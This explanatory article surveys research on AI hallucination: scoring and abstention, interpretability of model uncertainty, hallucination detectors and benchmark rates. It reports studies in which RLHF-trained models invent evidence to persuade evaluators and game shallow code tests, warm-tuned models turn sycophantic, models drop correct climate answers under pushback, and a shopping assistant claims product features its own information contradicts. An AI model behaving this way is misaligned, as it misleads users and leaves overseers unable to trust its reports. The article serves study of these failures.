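Abstaining has no benefit when the penalty is zero, so the researchers replaced the consistency check with a prompt that had the model pick the better of its two answers. The result at zero penalty therefore shows that, when the scoring rule is known, a system can use its second answer in whichever way the rule rewards. It doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

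Stating the rule also changed how often the models abstained. Claude Opus 4.5 had abstained on about a third of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question said that only correct answers would earn credit. Under the same instruction, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored slightly higher than o4-mini (21.8% against 20.2%). The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points and its accuracy by about six, so only around one in eleven of the extra answers was right, and most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

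Under the heavier penalties (L = 3 and L = 9), all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the penalty for an error was stated in the question. They usually abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. Somebody who asks how many people a lift can hold expects the system to recognise, without being told, that a wrong answer is dangerous. An open rubric tests whether a model can follow a given threshold, but not whether it would choose a sensible one. The scoring also makes no allowance for answers such as "I would guess 1837, but check it", which are often the most helpful ones.

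### Training on human approval

Many questions have no answer key, so developers often train models on people's judgements instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers adjust the first model to score well with the second. This training discourages errors that raters notice, but a convincing wrong answer can score as well as a right one if raters miss the error.

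*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, without any attempt to make the model deceptive. In its reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then had to choose one and argue for it. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and earned twice as much for a right decision. They judged answers from the model before and after RLHF without knowing which version had written them.

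In one version of the experiment, the training reward came from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. RLHF raised the share of answers that people approved by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people approved 46.7% of its answers before RLHF and 70.2% afterwards.

A second version used a reward based on people's judgements of this particular kind of argument. Approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

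The evaluators' comments helped explain why. The trained model picked favourable evidence from the passage, invented more, and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. A reader with three minutes could hardly catch this, because a passage of that length takes perhaps fifteen minutes to read.

Wen and colleagues found something similar in programming when they rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. They chose this reward because their evaluators usually checked programs with a few simple tests. The model learned to write programs that passed those tests but failed more difficult ones and were harder to read. Ten students had ten minutes to check each program, and their rate of approving incorrect ones rose by 18.3 points. Automatic scoring therefore doesn't remove the problem if its tests are as shallow as the human checks.

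The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models from this experiment.

These results come from two models with about seven billion parameters each, small even in 2024, and from evaluators who had a time limit. They show that ordinary RLHF can make errors harder to see, but the percentages don't apply to today's chatbots, whose developers use larger models and more varied training. The time limit is fairly realistic, because many people spend less than three minutes on a chatbot's answer.

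*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, found a related trade-off, in which methods that made models more persuasive on political issues also made their claims less accurate. This doesn't prove that the false claims made the models more persuasive. A model pushed to produce more arguments might persuade people by quantity, and make more mistakes because it runs out of points it has evidence for. In either case, a developer who optimised a campaign chatbot only for changing minds would probably get a less accurate chatbot. The finding concerns systems trained or instructed to persuade, so it is weaker evidence about a chatbot asked for a train time or a birthday.

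### Models retrained to sound warm

Developers also train chatbots to sound friendly, and that can reduce accuracy even if nobody rewards persuasion or approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with more empathy and informal language, without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o itself.

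The original and warm versions of each model answered the same questions, and the warm versions made more errors on all four tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. Across all the tests, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points.

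The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives the example of a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model answered that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model called the subject intriguing and wrote that many people believe he escaped and that declassified American documents supported the idea.

The gap between warm and original models also varied with the emotion in the user's message. It grew to 11.9 points when the message expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 when it expressed admiration for the model. When users included a false belief in the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the message was also emotional.

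The paper's abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 points, but the average increase for plain questions is 7.43 points. The averages reach 10 points only when the message expresses sadness or a false belief.

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so to test whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models' answers were somewhat shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect of warmth from 7.43 points to 6.99.

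This is strong evidence that warmth training caused the errors in these models, but it is less clear why. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns the style from human text may pick up the habit. Another possibility is that raters in earlier training preferred warm answers to correct ones. The study's error rates don't show whether warm models abstain less, because on three of the four tests the researchers left out refusals, including those in which the model claimed not to know.

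The five warm models were built for the experiment, and commercial developers may use more elaborate training that avoids the problem. Instructing three of the original models to be warm, rather than training them to be, had smaller and less consistent effects. But the danger extends to commercial products. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality after concern that it had made the chatbot more sycophantic.

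### Giving up correct answers

Researchers have found sycophancy in leading models without retraining them. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report on climate questions at the COP31 conference in Antalya. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with invented evidence.

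Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that all 15 models gave way under sustained pressure from users, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Some models ended up endorsing false claims, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first sign of disagreement, before the user had offered any reason. This figure excludes the answers that models kept, so it isn't the rate at which they abandon correct answers when somebody objects. Changing an answer without being given a reason is more worrying than changing it in response to the invented evidence. A careful person might also reconsider after seeing what looked like a new study, but "I don't think that is right" contains no information about the climate.

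Medical questions show a similar pattern. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and DeepSeek on 200 diagnostic cases. Gemini diagnosed 65.0% correctly when the wording was neutral, 53.0% when the prompt contained a misleading cue and 32.5% when it contained an authoritative one. Grok's scores under the same three conditions were 58.5%, 50.5% and 39.5%. A model may therefore repeat a doctor's suspected diagnosis if the doctor mentions it before asking for a second opinion.

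Sycophancy seems to extend well beyond science questions, to judgments that have no factually correct answer. The Decoder describes a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues (2026) in which eleven models judged whether people had behaved acceptably, in cases such as hanging rubbish on a tree in a park. Human judges sided with the person 39% of the time, while the models did so 77% to 94% of the time.

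The user's phrasing makes a difference, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*. As its title suggests, a user may do better to ask whether a claim is true than to assert it. This advice is easy to follow, but it helps only people who already suspect that the model might agree with them too readily.

The tests on most leaderboards can't detect this behaviour, because each question appears once and nobody disputes the answer. Longer conversations can reveal it. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) describes how researchers repeated false statements to seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All seven were more likely to accept falsehoods about obscure topics, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same falsehood.

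Four of the seven also corrected every error when given a second chance. Training a model never to change its answer would remove this benefit along with the sycophancy. A model should instead change wrong answers more readily than right ones. Unless it does, a user who objects and gets an apology learns very little about which answer was correct.

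## What models register about their own uncertainty

A chatbot often has some information about which of its answers are right, even if it gives up right answers as readily as wrong ones. For every token, a model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these, look for patterns and alter them to see how the output changes. The activations behind well-founded answers differ measurably from those behind unfounded ones, though the difference doesn't separate them perfectly and often doesn't show in the text.

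### Why Claude declined one question and guessed at another

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces what makes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answer a question or decline it. Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore built a substitute model out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. They used the substitute to form hypotheses about which features strengthen or weaken others, then tested these by changing activations in Claude itself.

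One test question was which sport Michael Batkin plays. Claude had no information about anyone of that name. It completed the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when a user asked the question in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

In a chat with Claude, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, so Claude answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. Researchers then asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, and switched on the "known answer" features. This made Claude invent an answer, and it named sports seemingly at random, including chess.

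The mechanism also failed without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and they suppressed the refusal. When the researchers damped these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Claude declined without this change when the question was about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study.

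A familiar name is a poor guide to whether a model has a particular fact. If recognising a name commonly suppresses a model's refusal to answer, the riskiest questions may concern people, books or drugs that appeared in its training data often enough for it to recognise them but not often enough for it to describe them accurately. Questions about completely obscure names would be safer, because the model would still refuse to answer them.

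This explanation is partial and covers a few cases in one model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes. They also had to push the features well beyond their normal activity to change Claude's answers. Switching on the features for unfamiliar names didn't make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan.

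### Neurons that predict errors

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of error in six open models. They measured how much each neuron contributed when the models answered trivia questions correctly and incorrectly, then trained a classifier to tell the two apart using few neurons. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough. In Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the classifier correctly labeled 83.6% of trivia answers as right or wrong, compared with 65.2% for a classifier using the same number of random neurons.

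It did even better, at 95.9%, on questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes the fictional medicine "volor pri octacap". But on the same test with Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen neurons scored 43.1%, while random ones scored 50.6%.

Amplifying these neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to go along with the user. The neurons also predicted errors in versions of the models that had only been pretrained, so later training probably didn't create the signal.

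A replication gives stronger evidence that "hallucination neurons" predict errors than that they cause them. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Small sets of neurons again predicted errors, especially on biomedical questions. But suppressing them in Gemma lowered the share of correct trivia answers only from 49.6% to 47.2%, and suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The researchers counted refusals as wrong answers, so the drop could reflect either more errors or more refusals.

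Nineteen of the 22 neurons examined were strongly correlated with neurons the classifier did not select. Information about likely errors seems to be spread widely through the model, so a classifier can find it in many places. Finding a few neurons that predict hallucinations is therefore weak evidence that those neurons produce them.

### Whether confidence affects the answer

A model could contain information about its own uncertainty that has no effect on its behavior. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four possible answers each. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to choose one. The researchers then added a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and the probability it had given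 its original answer predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty did.

The researchers changed the confidence signal directly in Gemma 3 27B, whose activations are open to inspection. While the model processed new questions, they added or subtracted the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered confidence and on 7.0% when they raised it. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, but it answered so many more that wrong answers rose from about 14% of all questions to about 43%.

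This is good evidence that an internal signal can govern whether a model answers, but GPT-4o used its signal poorly. When it could decline questions, its accuracy on those it answered was 69.1%, barely higher than when it had to answer all of them. Yet its probabilities separated right from wrong answers well. Their AUROC was 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen right answer had a 90% chance of getting a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, compared with 50% for random scores. A simple rule that withheld the least probable answers would probably have done much better than GPT-4o's own choices.

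The link between confidence and abstention also depends on the model and the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. When they told Gemma to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, their first wording had almost no effect until the threshold reached 80%, but some paraphrases worked well.

### Why stated confidence is unreliable

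Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that when a model rates its confidence in an answer, it draws on information it stored before reaching the request for a rating. Gemma 3 27B gathers this information at the line break straight after its answer. When the researchers copied the activations at that line break from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The stored information also predicted ratings better than token probabilities alone, so the rating reflects more than the answer's fluency.

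When smaller models state their confidence, they leave out much of the information their activations contain about whether an answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of three to nine billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. On the same questions, simple classifiers that read the models' activations reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that activations contained signs that a question had no answer even while the model invented one.

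*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause of inflated confidence in two models of about three billion parameters. The researchers took questions that the models had answered wrongly, replaced the wrong answer in the text with the right one, and asked for a confidence rating. In many cases, the model expressed less confidence in the right answer than in its own mistake. The researchers traced the inflated ratings to a small set of components in the middle and later layers. Adjusting these components in a Qwen model cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 49 percentage points to 11.

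That is a large improvement in calibration, but calibrated ratings can still be uninformative. A model that gets 20% of questions right and assigns 20% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its ratings don't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Training may also discourage models from expressing doubt. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) cites evidence that the human preference data used in post-training is biased against hedged text. This bias would add to the incentive to guess that comes from scoring abstentions as failures.

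### Semantic entropy, step by step

Users can ask a chatbot the same question several times, even though most can't inspect its activations. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024, turned this repeated questioning into a measurement.

The software first samples several answers to one question, usually ten. It then groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France. Another language model can make this judgement. Finally, the software calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, the formula is

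H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₘ ln pₘ)

where m is the number of groups and each p is the share of answers in one group. H is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. With ten answers it can't exceed ln 10, about 2.30, which it reaches when they all mean something different.

Suppose a model answers three questions ten times each. (The counts are invented.)

| Question | Answers grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
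|---|---|---|
| Which country's national music is fado? | Portugal (10) | 0 |
| When is a little-known person's birthday? | 3 July (4), 15 June (3), 1 January (2), 9 May (1) | 1.28 |
| What does PGGB stand for? | Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth (10) | 0 |

For the birthday, the entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28. A system with a threshold of, say, 0.7 would flag this answer and accept the one about fado. Grouping by meaning matters because the model might phrase "Portugal" in ten equally likely ways. Entropy over exact wordings would then be 2.30, and the system would flag a correct answer.

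The software can also group answers incorrectly. The researchers asked a model when BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The software put these answers in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy that ignored meaning scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on the models' activations scored 0.687. For longer texts, the researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much GPT-4's new answers to them varied. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

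### Errors that repeat

The PGGB row shows the method's main weakness. A model that has learned a false expansion from a bad glossary may give it in all ten samples, and its semantic entropy is then the same as for a correct answer given just as consistently. Drawing a hundred samples wouldn't help, a limit the *Nature* paper acknowledges.

A model can also be consistently wrong about facts that it gets right in other circumstances. *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of such errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had reported about 20% in one test of a Mistral model. Some of these errors had low semantic entropy, so sampling more answers would have made them look more trustworthy.

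Long answers add another difficulty because the model continues from its own earlier words, including any false ones. Once a biography contains an invented university, an invented degree from it may follow. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy in long answers from Qwen3 models of up to eight billion parameters. It was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run.

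The entropy measurement covers only false claims. If entropy also falls for true claims later in an answer, a detector that adjusted for the fall might still distinguish true claims from false ones. But a detector with a fixed threshold would miss more of the later errors, which outnumbered the initial ones by almost four to one in Chakrabarti's data. Larger models in the same family made fewer false claims, but a false claim was a stronger sign that the next would also be false. A claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the eight-billion-parameter model.

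### Newer detectors

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. The table shows the AUROC of five of the detectors on question answering.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Five sampled answers | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Stated confidence | The model's own rating | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
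| Perplexity | Probability of the answer's words | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| MIND | Activations | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.754 | 0.783 |
| SAPLMA | Activations, with labelled examples | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Semantic entropy did much worse in Li and colleagues' study than in the 2024 study, and even stated confidence scored higher on three of the four models. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues used half as many samples, newer models and a wider range of questions, including multiple choice. Still, perplexity scored higher than semantic entropy on all four models, and it can be calculated from the first answer with almost no extra computation, whereas semantic entropy requires several extra answers per question.

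Detectors that use activations did best, but SAPLMA had an advantage because it was trained on labelled answers to questions from the same datasets used in the test. In the 2024 study, a similar classifier was less accurate when it was tested on questions from a different dataset than the one it was trained on. A company that trained such a detector on trivia might therefore overestimate how well it would catch errors about medicines.

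How well detection works depends as much on the task as on the detector. SAPLMA reached 0.93 when Llama 3.1 8B had to call software tools, but no detector got above 0.70 on news summaries with any of the four models. Even a score of 0.81 means that when a right answer is compared with a wrong one, the detector rates the right answer as more suspicious about one time in five.

Combining signals may improve detection. *BEACON* (2026) feeds 31 signals into one detector, including semantic entropy and how stable an answer is when the question is reworded. Its best run scored 0.825, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone, though this was on the developers' own benchmark. *HalluSAE* (2026) found internal features that respond to particular mistakes, such as a changed number or a swapped name. A detector built on these features could show readers which detail to check.

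### Whether models are indifferent to truth

Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) distinguishes bullshitters, who are indifferent to the truth, from liars, who have to keep track of it to hide it.

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied the idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's motives. They argue that chatbots produce the soft kind because developers design language models to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it, not to be accurate. On this view, even a chatbot's true statements are bullshit, because it produces them with the same indifference to truth as its false ones.

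The argument explains well why a model deserves no credit for guessing a birthday correctly by luck. But it infers what a model does from what its designers trained it to do, and training for one goal can produce other abilities. When Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas were active between the prompt and the answer. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". Claude was trained to predict text, and it had learned to use a fact about geography because the fact helps with that task.

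Quattrociocchi and colleagues take a stronger position in their paper on Epistemia, their term for the condition in which plausibility replaces evaluation. They deny that language models form beliefs or track what is true, and they write that "there is no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations". They are right that a model generates both by the same procedure, but the activations that produce them differ, which is why a classifier reading those activations can score above an AUROC of 0.5, the level expected by chance.

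Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that these classifiers detect familiarity or hesitation instead of truth. The Karpathy error supports this reply, as do misconceptions that a model repeats with full confidence. But familiarity is still evidence of accuracy, though not proof, when models make fewer mistakes about familiar things. None of this affects the part of their thesis that concerns readers, because a signal that never appears in an answer can't help anyone evaluate that answer.

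### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference. They compare the probability p that a model assigns to a statement being true, which they call its internal belief, with whether it then claims that the statement is true or false. The index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average p for statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of p, q is the share of statements the model claims are true, and r is the correlation between p and the claims.

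Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If it calls the first two true and the others false, r is about 0.95 and the index is about 0.05. If it reverses every claim, r is about −0.95 but the index is still about 0.05, because a consistent liar's claims depend on the truth as closely as an honest speaker's. If it calls only the first and last statements true, the average probability is 0.5 both for the statements it calls true and for those it calls false, so r is zero and the index is 1. A model that called all four true would also look highly indifferent, but the formula gives no value in that case because there are no statements called false from which to calculate μ₀.

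Liang and colleagues found that training Llama models on user satisfaction raised the index by 0.285. They also had a model act as a shopping assistant and varied what it was told about a product. When it had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before this training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information said the feature was missing or unsuitable, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

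The model's measured beliefs changed much less than its claims, so the researchers conclude that it had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. Their evidence for those beliefs is indirect because they inferred them from the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The index compares two ways of questioning a model, so a high value may partly reflect the difference between the formats. The increase is still hard to reconcile with the idea that all language models are equally indifferent to truth, because the same model became much more indifferent after a change in training.

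### Information, control and belief

The dispute over whether models produce bullshit conflates three questions: whether a model carries information about truth, whether that information governs what the model writes, and whether it amounts to belief.

There is strong evidence that models carry information about their own uncertainty. Detectors that read activations do well above chance in several model families, though they miss many errors. Models are much less consistent in using this information to control what they say. Changing Gemma's confidence signal changed how often it abstained, but GPT-4o withheld many answers it would have got right, and the shopping assistant made claims that its own information contradicted. "Indifferent to truth" fairly describes that assistant after its training, but it is a poor description of a model that abstains when its confidence is low.

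Whether models have beliefs depends more on what the word means. Liang and colleagues speak of "effective belief", which requires only a measurable probability, and by that standard many models have beliefs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect a belief to rest on contact with the world, which text alone doesn't provide. Many people would also expect a belief to stay fairly stable unless there is new evidence. The models that dropped correct answers about the climate at the first sign of disagreement don't meet that standard.

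More experiments on activations may not settle whether a model has beliefs about its own uncertainty, but developers can use the signals without an answer. A car's fuel light carries information and can prompt a driver to stop, although nobody thinks the car believes it is running out of petrol. A chatbot could similarly warn users when its confidence is low, if its developers connect the signal to the text it produces.

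## How often models get facts wrong, and how the rates are calculated

A chatbot that made good use of its own uncertainty would decline to answer more often and give fewer wrong answers. Test results can hide or exaggerate this improvement because testers count different things as errors and divide the number of errors by different totals. For example, in early December 2026, the model with the most correct answers on one leading test answered only about 12% of the questions wrongly but had a hallucination rate of about 57%.

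### One set of answers, several rates

AA-Omniscience, run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses difficult factual questions to test what models can recall and whether they decline to answer when they can't. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announced the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 the company replaced it with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

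Suppose a model answers C of every 100 questions correctly and W wrongly. The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports three figures:

accuracy = C/100

hallucination rate = W/(100 − C)

net score = C − W

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, which includes wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

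The leader in early December was Claude Fable 5.2, which became available on 9 November according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At its highest setting it had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, and its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%. (Because the published figures are rounded, the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

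Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. One was Gemini 4 Argon, which Google was offering only to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested it. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Argon a net score of 46 and an accuracy of 48%, compared with 58% for Carbon. Argon's figures imply about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions.

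| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 48 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2 |
| Partly answered or not answered | 9 | 50 |
| Error rate (wrong ÷ all questions) | 12% | 2% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ not correct) | 57% | 4% |
| Wrong ÷ (correct + wrong) | 13% | 4% |
| Net score | 67 | 46 |

Argon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable but makes about a sixth as many errors, because it leaves roughly half the questions without a full answer. On the same 100 questions, Fable would give 31 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how serious an error is. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses L points, Fable scores 79 − 12L and Argon 48 − 2L, and the two are equal when L is 3.1. Fable is the better choice for a pub quiz, and Argon may be better for drug doses, provided that the user has another source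 for the questions it doesn't fully answer.

A model with a lower hallucination rate can still make more errors when the rate is calculated only over the questions it didn't answer correctly. For example, a hypothetical model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets 6 of the remaining 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 60%. Another that answers 40 correctly and gets 12 of the remaining 60 wrong has a rate of 20%, even though it makes twice as many errors.

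The rate can rise even when a model improves. If Argon learned the answers to 25 of the questions it now leaves blank and nothing else changed, it would still make the same two errors, but its hallucination rate would rise from about 4% to about 7%. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have the best possible rate, zero. In December, LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, 8%, although judging by its name it has only 1.7 billion parameters.

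The hallucination rate helps a developer judge whether a model declines to answer when it should, but it is a poor guide to how often a user will be misled. A better measure of that is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions the model attempts. On these deliberately difficult questions, it is about 13% for Fable and 4% for Argon.

Settings and question sets also affect the rates. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 4% with a medium amount of reasoning before each answer and 11% with a high amount. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon's rate on the first version of the test as 15%, which implies about 8 wrong answers per 100, compared with 2 on the new version. The new version removed easy questions, which should have made errors more common, so something else about the questions, the marking or the model must have changed. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra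 was almost the same on both versions, at 51% on the old one and 50% on the new one.

### Long answers with checked citations

AA-Omniscience asks for short answers, but people often want an explanation with sources and then ask follow-up questions. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations of this kind. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers. The instructions tell the model being tested to cite a source for every factual claim.

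A grading program extracts individual claims, looks for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or if the source doesn't support what the model wrote. Reading the full text can catch errors that a reader would miss by checking only that the source exists. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time.

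Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the grader looks for software packages, imports and functions that don't exist. A response fails if it contains even one invented function.

The researchers used all 200 programming questions, for 600 responses. To save money, they used 100 of the 250 questions in each of the other subjects and sampled five claims per answer, for up to 1,500 claims per subject. The table shows the hallucination rates of two models released in late 2025.

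| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. The improvements were largest in research and medicine. With search, the rate rose by two or three points for GPT-5.2 on law and for Claude on programming, but rises that small could easily be chance in samples of this size. Search seems to help a lot when the answer is in a document the model can find and open, but not to help every model in every subject.

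Search helped models cite real references more than it helped them represent those references correctly. On research questions, it cut the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, the share of unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the remaining problem to research papers that are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results.

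The 84% hallucination rate on research questions includes true claims attributed to the wrong paper, not just false claims. HalluHard comes closer than most tests to measuring whether a claim is unfounded, which is a stricter standard than whether it is true. The 30.2% in the average row gives equal weight to three percentages of claims and one percentage of whole responses, so it isn't an error rate for either claims or responses.

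The choice of questions matters at least as much. OpenAI's GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of around 1% without web search on LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics, while GPT-5 averaged 71.8% without search on HalluHard. Someone could truthfully report either figure as GPT-5's hallucination rate. Half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with between 5 and 30 citations, and the test also requires models to cite sources, which gives them another way to fail.

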